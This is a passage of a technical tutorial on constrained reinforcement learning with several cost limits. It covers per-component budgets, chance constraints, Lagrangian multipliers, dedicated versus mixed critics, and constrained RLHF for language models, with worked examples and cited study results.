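| | 25, 0 | 3.72 | 7.86, 1.03 | 8.89 |
| | 0, 25 | 2.64 | 1.40, 5.23 | 6.63 |
| | 15, 15 | 5.16 | 5.31, 4.11 | 9.42 |

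Loosening one budget raised mainly the matching cost. In CarPush2, a hazard budget of 25 raised the hazard cost from 1.59 to 7.86, while the pillar cost stayed at about 1. A single combined limit wouldn't let a designer loosen one constraint separately. However, the control is imprecise. With every budget at zero, the car in CarGoal2 still entered hazards on 2.66 steps per episode (95% interval ±1.74).

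Vase contact in CarGoal2 was the exception, because a budget of 25 barely changed its cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires attribute this to contacts being rare. Another reason may be that the car usually moved a vase when it touched one. In each CarGoal2 row, the components add up to slightly more than the total, and the difference nearly equals the vase-contact cost. At budgets of 15, for example, the difference is 0.84 and the contact cost is 0.82. If the total counts each unsafe step once, a vase also moved on almost every step with contact. A larger contact budget would then have little effect, because the limit on moving vases would still apply.

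With a limit of 25 on each of the three components, the total cost was 27.85 in CarGoal2 and 35.93 in CarButton2, above the benchmark's limit of 25 on the total. Three limits of 25 allow a total of up to 75. A designer who also cares about the total has to limit it separately or choose component limits that add up to the desired total.

The same algorithm with one merged cost gave these results:

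| Task | One merged cost: return, total cost | Component budgets of 15: return, total cost |
|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 12.5, 17.2 | 14.15, 12.45 |
| CarButton2 | 4.7, 16 | 5.64, 16.86 |
| CarPush2 | 5.3, 12.4 | 5.16, 9.42 |

CarGoal2 shows the clearest gain, with more return at a lower cost. Any limit on the average total cost that allows the policy with a cost of 17.2 also allows the one with 12.45, so such a limit can't explain the gain. The improvement must come from how the agents learned or from the use of excess cost. The component version also had extra critics and multipliers, and its result in the comparison was chosen from several budget combinations after testing. The study gives good evidence that component limits can steer individual costs, but weaker evidence that they improve the final score.

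### How designers choose the limits

Some limits come from outside the learning problem, such as an equipment rating or a legal speed limit. Research tasks often have no such limit, so experimenters set one based on how agents behave. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) set the cost target on six Safety Gym tasks at half the cost that a trained agent accumulates when it is unaware of penalties.

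This makes the target stricter than the agent's ordinary behaviour, which is useful for comparing algorithms. But it is an odd safety standard, because a more reckless robot would get looser limits even though speeding and leaving the boundary would be no less harmful. If an unconstrained circling robot speeds on 200 steps and leaves the boundary on 8, for example, the rule gives limits of 100 and 4.

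Another approach is to train at several limits and compare the returns. Moghimi and Ávila Pires did this in a simpler driving task with one merged cost, using a version of their agent that constrains average cost. The agent's return was 7.5 with a limit of 0, 34.0 with 5, 36.3 with 15 and 36.8 with 25. A designer who saw these figures would probably choose 5, because raising the limit from 5 to 25 adds less than 3 points of return.

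The number of possible combinations of limits grows quickly with the number of components. Four possible limits for each of three components make 64 combinations, which require 64 training runs if each needs its own agent. A policy that takes the limits as inputs avoids the retraining but may handle any single combination less precisely. The designer also needs to check that some policy can meet all the limits together.

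An agent may not meet the limit it is trained with. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained a version of PPO with a budget of 5, using Sauté, a method that adds the unspent budget to the agent's state. The agent stayed within budget in five of six speed-limit tasks and in none of 16 navigation tasks. Its average cost was still lower in all 22 tasks than with a budget of 25. A designer can therefore train with a stricter limit than she needs, and then compare the measured cost with the limit she needs.

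### Limits on the probability of a violation

An agent can meet a limit on expected cost and still exceed it in many episodes. In the same simpler task, the agent that constrained average cost had a mean cost of 24.4 under a budget of 25, but it exceeded the budget in 36% of test episodes, with a mean cost of 46.0 in those episodes. The agent that constrained excess cost exceeded the budget in 9% of episodes, and its return was only slightly lower, at 33.3 compared with 34.0.

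A designer can also use chance constraints, which Ray and colleagues mention, to directly cap the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some level. If $N_i$ is the number of steps on which the robot breaks rule $i$, the strictest version caps $P(N_i \ge 1)$, the probability of breaking the rule at all. Two robots can each average one violation per episode and still differ on this measure. The probability is 100% for a robot that breaks the rule on a single step of every episode, but 1% for a robot that breaks it on 100 steps in one episode out of 100.

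Because $N_i$ is a whole number, $P(N_i \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N_i]$. An expected-cost limit of 0.05 therefore guarantees a risk of at most 5%, but it may be far too strict for the second robot. It is more exact to assign a cost of 1 to the first violation in an episode and 0 to later ones. The expected undiscounted cost return then equals the probability of a violation, and ordinary algorithms for constrained problems apply. The agent's state must record whether the violation has already happened, because otherwise the cost would depend on more than the current state and action.

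With several rules, the designer may start from one overall risk, such as a 5% chance per episode of breaking any rule. If $A$ is the event that the robot speeds and $B$ the event that it leaves the boundary, then

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A) + P(B).$$

This is the union bound, which lets her replace the overall limit with two limits of 2.5% without knowing how the two events are related. She could instead choose 4% for speeding and 1% for the boundary if she takes the boundary more seriously.

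Meeting the two smaller limits guarantees meeting the overall one, but the split can be stricter than necessary. How much stricter depends on how often both violations occur in the same episode. With each risk at its limit, the overall risk is exactly 5% if the violations never occur together, and $1 - 0.975^2$, or 4.94%, if they are independent. If the robot always breaks both rules in the same episodes, the overall risk is only 2.5%, half of what she was willing to accept.

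Smaller limits are also harder to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 2.5%, a robot must complete 119 test episodes in a row without a violation. If ten rules split the same 5% limit equally, each gets 0.5%, and verifying that takes 598 such episodes.

### Separate thresholds for language models

Designers of language models face the same choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then trains to score well on the reward model. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, adds a cost model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains that Safe RLHF learns a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness from separate sets of human judgements. Training maximises the expected reward under one limit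 on the expected cost. Because that limit covers all kinds of harmful answer together, more of one kind can offset less of another.

Later methods mostly change how the limit works. The high-confidence paper replaces the limit on expected cost with a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model is safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes this method and two other successors, one that constrains the distribution of outcomes and one that trains by supervised learning. Its own method does not change the model's weights and instead applies the trade-off while the model writes its answer. None of these changes by itself divides harmfulness into components.

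The limit is also harder to interpret than a count of steps. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) tested several thresholds, found that looser ones made answers more helpful but less harmless, and settled on 1.495 as a good compromise. That number is in the units of a learned cost model, so nobody could have derived it from a description of the harm.

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues instead set thresholds for separate reward-model components to avoid over-optimisation, in which a language model keeps raising its score after its answers have stopped improving. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements a constrained method of this kind. The experimenters first train a model to maximise the reward score and compare that score with one from a more trusted "gold" model, to find the reward score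 at which training should stop. They then train a new model to reach that score while staying close to the original language model. Each reward model has its own multiplier between −1 and 1, so the weight on a score can turn negative. But the reimplementation uses only one reward model, so it doesn't test how several thresholds work together.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the general form. They divide the objectives into a set $\mathcal{S}$ that the designer is willing to trade off and a set $\mathcal{H}$ that must each reach a minimum. If $R_k$ is the learned reward for objective $k$, the problem is

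$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in \mathcal{S}} w_k R_k\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_j] \ge b_j \;\text{ for each } j \in \mathcal{H}.$$

The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The weights $w_k$ set how the objectives in $\mathcal{S}$, such as helpfulness and conciseness, trade off against each other. Each objective in $\mathcal{H}$ has its own threshold $b_j$ and multiplier, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. A minimum on a safety reward is the same as a limit on a cost with the opposite sign.

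Moghimi and Ávila Pires's convergence proof assumes that some single policy keeps every cost below its threshold by a fixed margin. This condition is stronger than feasibility, and designers can't always meet it. No policy can meet it under the excess-cost constraint in the driving experiments, because an average excess is never below zero. This is partly why they allow a small tolerance.

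## A separate critic and multiplier for each constraint

After choosing a limit for each component cost, the designer still needs a way to train the robot to meet those limits. Fixed penalties get less practical with every rule she adds. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated game character that had to reach a goal while obeying up to three rules, such as staying off lava. They tried seven penalty weights per rule. With one rule, every weight produced a character that obeyed it, and many also did well at reaching the goal. With two rules, 2 of the 49 combinations worked, and with three rules, none of the 343 did.

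Instead of this search, Lagrangian methods adjust the weights during training. Each constraint has its own weight, the multiplier $\lambda_i$, which rises while that constraint's cost return is above its limit and falls while it is below.

### The Lagrangian and its update

The Lagrangian combines the reward and all the constraints in one function:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i \big(J_i(\pi) - d_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

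To see how this represents the original problem, fix a policy and look for the multipliers that make $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds some limit, raising that constraint's multiplier lowers $\mathcal{L}$ without end. If the policy meets every limit, each term $\lambda_i(J_i - d_i)$ is zero or negative, so subtracting it can't reduce $\mathcal{L}$ below $J_r$, and the minimum is $J_r$ itself, at $\lambda = 0$. A policy that maximises this minimum is therefore the best policy within the limits:

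$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda).$$

Training moves the policy to increase $\mathcal{L}$ and the multipliers to decrease it. The derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\lambda_i$ is $-(J_i - d_i)$, so a downhill step of size $\eta$, stopped at zero, is

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(J_i - d_i)\big).$$

Suppose the circling robot averages 24 steps of speeding and 3 steps out of bounds, against limits of 20 and 5. Its multipliers are $(1, 0.05)$ and $\eta = 0.05$. The update gives

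$$\lambda_1 = 1 + 0.05\,(24 - 20) = 1.2, \qquad \lambda_2 = \max\big(0,\; 0.05 + 0.05\,(3 - 5)\big) = 0.$$

The penalty for speeding goes up by a fifth, and the penalty for leaving the boundary disappears. If the two costs shared a single limit of 25, the robot's total of 27 would raise the shared multiplier by 0.1. That would also increase the penalty for leaving the boundary, although the robot is already within its boundary limit.

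The terms $\lambda_i d_i$ don't depend on the policy, so between multiplier updates the robot does ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$. A policy-gradient method uses the matching advantage,

$$A = A_r - \sum_i \lambda_i A_i.$$

For the wide turn in the earlier example, the reward advantage was +3 and the boundary cost advantage was +0.5. With $\lambda_2 = 2$, the combined advantage is +2, so the robot still learns to take the turn. It learns to avoid the turn only when $\lambda_2$ is above 6.

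This form is standard. The power-system benchmark *PowerZooJax* (2026) trains its PPO baselines with a vector of multipliers. For problems with several constraints, *SafeDiSTL*, the paper on teams of robots, describes using one multiplier per budget and summing the cost advantages.

### When the multipliers can find the best policy

The algorithm just described doesn't compute the worst multipliers for each policy. It improves the policy under the current multipliers and then adjusts the multipliers slowly, which amounts to solving the problem in the opposite order:

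$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda).$$

Let $P(d)$ be the highest reward a policy can earn within the limits $d$. A policy that meets the limits has $\mathcal{L} \ge J_r$ for any multipliers, so the second problem's value is never below $P(d)$. It can be higher, and the difference is called the duality gap. If the gap isn't zero, no choice of multipliers gives a penalised problem whose optimal value is $P(d)$.

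When rewards and costs are bounded, two conditions together rule out a gap. The first, Slater's condition, is that some single policy keeps every cost return strictly below its limit. The second is that the achievable combinations of reward and cost returns form a convex set, meaning any weighted average of two achievable combinations is also achievable. The second condition holds if the agent can choose at random between any two policies at the start of each episode, because its returns are then weighted averages of the two policies' returns.

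In the two-state example from the first section, the best reward within the limit was 0.5, which the agent earned by moving right in a third of the episodes that began on the left. An agent that can't randomise earns only 0.25, by always staying. For both agents, the Lagrangian's maximum at a multiplier $\lambda$ is the larger of $0.25 + 0.25\lambda$ for staying and $1 - 0.5\lambda$ for moving. That maximum is smallest at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals 0.5, so the gap is zero for the agent that randomises and 0.25 for the other.

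*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap. A neural network of fixed size can't represent every mixture of policies, so the result holds only approximately for the agents people train. The result also assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy for each set of multipliers, which deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee.

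Some guarantees cover neural networks. In *Global Convergence of Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Neural Critic*, Satheesh, Barman and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation. Both bounds shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors and the networks' errors. At that rate, halving them takes about 16 times as many steps.

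### Multipliers as prices

At the optimum, each multiplier satisfies

$$\lambda_i^*\,(J_i - d_i) = 0,$$

a condition called complementary slackness. The update rule explains it. If a cost return stays above its limit, the multiplier keeps rising, and if it stays below, the multiplier keeps falling until it reaches zero. The update can therefore settle only where the cost return equals its limit or the multiplier is zero. A constraint with slack has a multiplier of zero at the optimum, and a constraint with a positive multiplier holds with equality.

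A positive multiplier also measures how much reward the limit costs. If the duality gap is zero, $\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda^*) \le P(d)$ for every policy, which rearranges to

$$J_r(\pi) \le P(d) + \sum_i \lambda_i^*\big(J_i(\pi) - d_i\big).$$

Now suppose the designer changes the limits to $d'$. Any policy within the new limits has $J_i \le d_i'$, so

$$P(d') \le P(d) + \sum_i \lambda_i^*\,(d_i' - d_i).$$

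Each extra unit of limit $i$ can therefore raise the best reward by at most $\lambda_i^*$. Where $P$ is smooth, $\lambda_i^*$ is the exact rate at which the best reward rises with the limit. If speeding earns the robot 1 extra point per step and leaving the boundary earns 3, the optimal multipliers are $(1, 3)$, and raising the boundary limit from 5 to 6 raises the best total from 35 to 38.

The return gained per extra unit of cost can change sharply within one task. Spoor and colleagues trained PPO agents with adjustable multipliers on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each with one cost, at two cost limits per task. In a task where a small robot drives to goals, the return rose from 6.6 to 22.8 as the cost rose from 9.1 to 25.5, or about 1 point per unit of cost. In a circling task, raising the limit from 10 to 25 raised the average cost from 9.6 to 19.9, but the return stayed at about 42.

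A multiplier is measured in reward per unit of cost, so the designer can't compare a multiplier per megawatt with a multiplier per step. It also doesn't measure harm. The boundary's multiplier is 3 because the robot could earn 3 points by going outside, and it would still be 3 if there were no people on the other side.

### One weighted cost with the optimal multipliers

The optimal multipliers supply the weights for a merged cost that earns exactly as much reward as the separate limits do. Define

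$$c_w = \sum_i \lambda_i^* c_i, \qquad D = \sum_i \lambda_i^* d_i,$$

and let $J_w$ be the cost return of $c_w$. The merged problem is to maximise $J_r$ subject to $J_w \le D$.

Any policy that meets all the separate limits also meets the merged one, so the merged problem's best reward is at least $P(d)$. For the other direction, take any policy with $J_w \le D$. Then $-(J_w - D) \ge 0$, and

$$J_r(\pi) \;\le\; J_r(\pi) - \big(J_w(\pi) - D\big) \;=\; \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda^*) \;\le\; P(d).$$

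The last step uses the zero duality gap. The two problems therefore have the same best reward.

The merged problem and the one with separate constraints don't have the same best policies. For the robot, the merged constraint is $J_1 + 3J_2 \le 35$. A robot with cost returns of $(20, 5)$ earns 35 extra points. So does one that speeds on 35 steps and never leaves the boundary, and so does one that never speeds and averages about 11.7 steps outside. All three are optimal in the merged problem, but only the first meets both limits. Merging also drops any rule with slack, because its weight is zero.

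Adjustable multipliers change when the robot's behavior moves toward one of the bad solutions. If it speeds on 35 steps and stays inside the boundary, the multiplier on speeding goes up and the one on the boundary goes down. For the same behavior, a merged cost with fixed weights is exactly at its limit, so it doesn't push the robot to change.

The weights also depend on the reward, so nobody knows them before solving the problem with separate constraints. If the payoffs were swapped, for example, the correct weights would be $(3, 1)$. Under the designer's earlier guess, $J_1 + 4J_2 \le 40$, the best robot would speed on 40 steps.

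### Mixed and dedicated critics

The multiplier update needs only the cost returns $J_i$, which the agent can measure by averaging the costs of recent episodes. The policy update also needs advantages, which are estimated using critics.

A mixed critic is one network that estimates the future total of $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) uses this design for constrained problems. Its algorithm keeps a running average of each cost and a multiplier for each constraint, but trains a single critic on the penalised reward. An algorithm with a mixed critic can therefore enforce separate limits, since it merges the costs only when estimating future totals.

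A separate critic estimates the reward and each cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one critic for the reward and one for the cost as the usual arrangement in safe reinforcement learning. With $k$ costs, there are $k + 1$ critics. *Fused Constrained Policy Reuse Optimization for Wireless Resource Allocation* (2026) trains a separate network for each return to divide radio resources among users.

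If every critic were perfect, the choice wouldn't matter. The expected total of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected totals, so

$$V_{\text{mix}}(s) = V_r(s) - \sum_i \lambda_i V_i(s),$$

and both designs would give the same advantages. They differ in how their errors arise as the multipliers change.

Suppose that from some state the robot will, on average, earn 20 more points of reward, spend 4 more steps speeding and spend 1 more step out of bounds. With multipliers of $(1, 1)$, the mixed critic's target is $20 - 4 - 1 = 15$. If the multipliers change to $(3, 1)$, the target falls by 8 to $20 - 12 - 1 = 7$, although the robot behaves as before. In general, the target changes by $-\sum_i \Delta\lambda_i V_i(s)$. The dedicated critics' targets stay at 20, 4 and 1, and the new multipliers take full effect as soon as the agent combines the advantages.

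The mixed critic has to relearn its estimate from data. If each training update closes 10% of the gap, the estimate is still 2.8 points too high after ten updates. The error is larger if the multiplier keeps changing. If the multiplier rises by 0.2 per update, as in the worked example, the target falls by 0.8 each time and the estimate ends up between 7 and 8 points too high.

The error from this lag is proportional to the cost still to come. A state that leads to 4 steps of speeding is valued 8 points too high, while a state that leads to none has the right value. Because an advantage depends on differences between values, these unequal errors don't cancel, and the stale critic understates the benefit of slowing down just when the multiplier is rising to make the robot slow down.

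The amount of bias that reaches the policy depends on how heavily the algorithm relies on the critic. If the algorithm computes advantages from complete episodes, it can apply the current multipliers to the recorded costs, and errors in the critic add noise without changing the average update. The bias enters when the critic's estimate replaces some of the rewards and costs recorded later in the episode, as happens to some degree in most versions of PPO.

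*Why Dedicated Critics* (Yang, Huang and Wang, ICML 2026) gives the first theoretical analysis of this choice. It proves that drift in the multipliers biases a mixed critic but not dedicated critics. The experiments used a simple example and a realistic simulation of a power system with several constraints. In the power system, the agent with dedicated critics satisfied the constraints and the agent with a mixed critic did not.

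Another remedy is to change the multipliers slowly enough for the mixed critic to keep up. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* gives the multipliers their own step size. Spoor and colleagues describe an older convergence result, due to Borkar, that requires the multipliers to change more slowly than both the policy and the critic. Slow multipliers also respond slowly to violations, so a robot that exceeds its speed limit goes on doing so for longer. If the multipliers eventually settle, the drift stops and the two designs should end up similar, but if they keep oscillating, the mixed critic never catches up.

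Using a separate critic for each constraint removes the drift in the critics' targets that comes from the multipliers, but the targets still move because the true future cost changes whenever the policy does. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) bounds a critic's error by a sum of terms, one of which comes from this remaining movement and grows with the square of the ratio of the policy's step size to the critic's.

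### Tests of separate critics

*Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (Huang, Yang and Wang, 2026) applies the dedicated design to neighbourhood batteries. In its simulation, rooftop solar panels push voltages up during the day, and electric cars charging at night pull them down. The agent controls the batteries and solar inverters every five minutes, and its reward is the negative of the operating cost. Its three constraints limit how far voltages go outside 0.95 to 1.05 times normal, the number of places where they do, and how far power lines exceed their capacity.

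The agent has one reward critic and three cost critics. Huang and colleagues compared it with an otherwise identical agent that combined the three costs in a single cost critic. They ran both on standard test networks with 33 and 69 connection points, or buses, and averaged the results over 100 test days and five runs.

| Network | Cost critics | Operating cost (AUD per day) | Voltage excess | Voltage violations | Line overload |
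|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | One | 1,408.6 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.20 |
| | Three | 1,382.4 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| 69 buses | One | 3,118.4 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| | Three | 3,060.7 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1.15 |

Separate critics cut voltage excess per bus and step by 52% on the smaller network and 41% on the larger. Violations per bus and step fell by 36% and 24%, respectively. Overload per line and step fell by only 6% and 10%, which is within the variation between runs. Operating cost was also slightly lower, so the agent didn't give up reward to achieve these reductions.

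This is good evidence for separate cost critics, but weaker evidence about target drift. The comparison agent's critic covered only the costs, not the reward. Its target drifted if it weighted the costs by the current multipliers, but if it used their plain sum, the target stayed fixed and the damage had another cause. Perhaps the violation count, which was about ten times as large as the voltage excess, dominated the sum. The battery study and *Why Dedicated Critics* also have the same three authors, so the design still lacks an independent test.

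They also compared the whole design with fixed penalties. On the smaller network, PPO with weighted penalties in its reward had a voltage excess of 1.28. An agent with multipliers and dedicated critics, but without the network encoder used in the table above, reduced this to 0.77 and raised operating cost by 2%. On the larger network, the excess fell from 1.60 to 1.03 and operating cost rose by 10%. The encoder, which represents how electricity flows between buses, contributed at least as much as the critics, since the excess on the smaller network was 0.52 with the encoder and only one cost critic.

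Separate critics may help even when no multiplier is changing. In *Critic Architecture Matters*, Yardımcı (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk and reach for targets, using either one critic for all objectives or one for walking and one for reaching. With two critics, the robot reached its targets 3.5 times faster. The objectives were rewards without limits, so a changing multiplier can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that each critic had a simpler quantity to learn. If so, this may also explain some of the benefit in the battery study.

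### Direct Behavior Specification

Four years earlier, in work at the game company Ubisoft, Roy and colleagues had given each constraint its own critic and multiplier, alongside the critic for the reward. They wanted designers to specify a character's behaviour directly, by stating how often each event may happen. Every cost is an indicator, so its limit is a rate, such as standing in lava on at most 1% of steps.

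An ordinary multiplier has no upper bound. If the agent takes a long time to discover how to satisfy a constraint, the multiplier grows throughout, and the policy updates grow with it. Roy and colleagues keep the weights bounded with a softmax, a formula that turns any set of numbers into positive weights with a sum of 1:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_i \lambda_i.$$

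Training adjusts the numbers $z_i$ instead of the multipliers. The reference $a_0$ is fixed, and $\lambda_0$ is the weight on the reward. No weight exceeds 1, but the penalty relative to the reward, $\lambda_i/\lambda_0 = e^{z_i - a_0}$, can still grow as large as necessary. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so a constraint with slack keeps some penalty, whereas complementary slackness requires its multiplier to be zero.

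They tested the formula by imposing an impossible constraint, that the character never touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps, and then a feasible one for another 2.5 million. Without the softmax, the multiplier kept growing, the critic's errors diverged and performance collapsed. Adding the softmax kept both the multiplier and the critic's errors bounded.

Normalised weights create a new problem when there are many constraints, because the reward's weight can become very small. If $a_0 = 0$ and five constraints each reach $z_i = 3$, the reward's weight is $1/(1 + 5e^3)$, or about 1%. Because of this, the character in the experiments failed the task when all five constraints applied, settling into a trivial behaviour that satisfied them all, although it could reach the goal while satisfying any one of them on its own.

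Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a success constraint, which required the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The multiplier on this constraint grew while the agent fell short. Whenever that multiplier was larger than $\lambda_0$, they also used it as the weight on the reward, so the agent could learn from the reward's frequent signals of progress as well as from rare successes. With this change, the agent learned to meet all five constraints and reach the goal within 10 million steps. In a larger game world with four behavioural constraints, it succeeded within 50 million steps.

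The failure with five constraints happened even though each constraint had its own critic, so accurate estimates of each cost aren't enough. The constraints may also push the policy in conflicting directions, and the best route to a good policy may pass through policies that break several limits at once.

### The scale of a cost

The units of a cost don't affect the optimum, but they do affect the speed of training. Suppose the designer counts each step of speeding as 10 instead of 1 and raises the limit from 20 to 200, which leaves the rule unchanged. In the worked example, the cost return is now 240, so the multiplier rises by $0.05 \times 40 = 2$ instead of 0.2. Each step of speeding also counts as 10, so the penalty for one step rises by 20 instead of 0.2, a hundred times as much.

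In general, multiplying a cost and its limit by $k$ makes the multiplier grow $k$ times as fast, and the penalty then multiplies that by the enlarged cost:

$$\Delta(\lambda_i\, k\, c_i) = \eta\,k\,(J_i - d_i)\; k\,c_i = k^2\,\eta\,(J_i - d_i)\,c_i.$$

Multiplying a cost and its limit by $k$ divides the optimal multiplier by $k$, which leaves the final penalty unchanged. But if the step size stays the same, switching a voltage error from a fraction to a percentage makes its penalty grow 10,000 times as fast, and the penalty is likely to overshoot. Cost components in different units can therefore respond at very different speeds under a single step size.

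She can correct for this by dividing that constraint's step size by $k^2$. Alternatively, she can divide each cost by its limit, so that every constraint becomes $J_i/d_i \le 1$. For the robot, this makes the penalty for a step out of bounds grow 16 times as fast as the penalty for a step of speeding when both exceed their limits by the same number of steps. This choice gives the boundary constraint priority, which may suit her because its limit is tighter.

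Some implementations instead remove each cost's scale from the policy update. Huang and colleagues standardise each advantage to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 within each batch. Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that both count equally when $\lambda = 1$. Multiplying a cost by $k$ then makes its penalty grow $k$ times as fast, rather than $k^2$ times, because the multiplier update still uses the original units. The battery study used one step size for all three multipliers. If the violation count and the voltage excess had exceeded their limits by the same proportion, the count's multiplier would have risen about ten times as fast as the voltage multiplier.

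After such rescaling, a multiplier no longer measures reward per unit of cost. Estimating this rate requires comparing the returns at different cost limits.

### Oscillating and sensitive multipliers

A multiplier responds to past violations, so it tends to adjust late. Suppose the robot can speed on up to 100 steps per episode and gains 1 point for each. It speeds on all 100 steps when $\lambda_1$ is below 1 and on none when $\lambda_1$ is above 1. With $\eta = 0.001$ and a limit of 20, the multiplier rises by 0.08 after a fast episode and falls by 0.02 after a slow one. It therefore rises once for every four times it falls, and the robot averages 20 steps of speeding per episode over training. But no policy during training speeds on 20 steps, and whether the final one speeds on every step or none depends on when training stops.

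Real agents change more gradually, but the same delay makes their costs swing. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) attributes the swings to the multiplier adding up past violations. *TRIDENT* (2026) objects that the agent takes unsafe actions during these swings, and replaces the multipliers with a constraint on every policy update. This objection matters most for a robot that trains in the real world, since unsafe actions in a simulator don't hurt anyone.

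A common way to damp the swings comes from control engineering. Stooke and colleagues proposed it in 2020, and Spoor and colleagues give the update as

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\xi + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big),$$

where $\xi = J - d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running sum of past excesses, kept at or above zero, and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost. The middle term alone is essentially the ordinary update. The first drops as soon as the excess ends, and the last responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit.

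Spoor and colleagues compared this controller with the ordinary update and with the best fixed multiplier for each limit. They used eight tasks with two limits each and trained ten agents per setting for 35 million steps. Near the end of training, the average cost exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 settings with the ordinary update and in 7 with each of the other methods. It was never more than 3 units over with the ordinary update, but the controller finished at 27.5 in the goal task with a limit of 10. They tested only one configuration of the controller, with $K_D = 0$, so better tuning might change the ranking.

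To choose the fixed multipliers, Spoor and colleagues trained agents with 25 values between 0.1 and 10 in each task. The best value depended heavily on both the task and the limit, and even that value gave inconsistent results. In one running task with a limit of 400, its average cost was 284, with a standard deviation of 428 across the ten agents. One would expect this variation near the optimal multiplier, where an agent is almost indifferent between breaking a rule and obeying it, so small chance differences in training decide which it learns.

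Each of the eight tasks has only one cost, so the study can't show how several multipliers affect one another. With two constraints, raising one multiplier changes the policy and therefore both cost returns. Swings in one constraint could then cause swings in the other.

Other methods add a penalty that depends on the size of the current excess. In *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, the penalty starts at a threshold cost and grows with the square of the excess above it. A larger multiplier lowers this threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a related approach to constraints that must hold in every state. These constraints need a different multiplier for each state, which a neural network predicts. They found that existing ways to stabilize a single multiplier were inadequate for such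 a network, so they trained it by regression toward a target value.

### The cost of more critics

In the battery study, adding three cost critics to plain PPO raised the parameter count on the smaller network from 0.10 million to 0.24 million. The time per decision rose from 0.34 to 0.49 milliseconds, which is trivial for an agent that acts every five minutes. A trained agent doesn't need critics to choose actions, so it can run without them. They mainly add computation during training, and in robot simulations the physics often takes up much of that time already.

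A critic with several heads reduces the extra work by processing the state in one shared network, with a small separate output for each quantity. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) uses such a critic for agents that train in several environments at once, where each additional environment needs only one more linear layer. The same structure can give each cost its own output and a target that doesn't depend on the multipliers. Because the outputs share most of their parameters, a cost with large errors can dominate what the shared network learns, so the designer has to scale the costs carefully here too.

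## Constraints that overlap or conflict during training

Constraints can still interfere with one another when each has its own critic and multiplier, because they all act on the same policy. A policy change that slows the robot may also keep it inside the boundary, or it may break a minimum-speed rule. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) classify pairs of constraints by how they interact and leave some constraints out of each update.

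### The angle between two cost gradients

The gradient $g_i = \nabla_\theta J_i$ is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises cost $i$ fastest. Training reduces the cost by moving the other way. Yao and colleagues compare two constraints by the cosine of the angle between their gradients,

$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_j \rVert},$$

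which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Two constraints are gradient-redundant if the cosine is at least a threshold $\kappa$, and gradient-conflicting if it is at most $-\sigma$. They are independent if it lies between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. When $\eta$ is smaller than the other two thresholds, some pairs fit none of the definitions.

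Suppose the circling robot gets a third rule, a minimum speed, with a cost of 1 on each step when it drives too slowly. Its policy has only two parameters, one for driving speed and one for how much it weaves. At the current policy, the gradients are $(5, 0)$ for speeding, $(4, 3)$ for the boundary and $(-4, 3)$ for low speed. Driving faster increases speeding and boundary crossings but reduces low speed. Weaving takes the robot over the line and also slows it down. All three gradients have length 5, so

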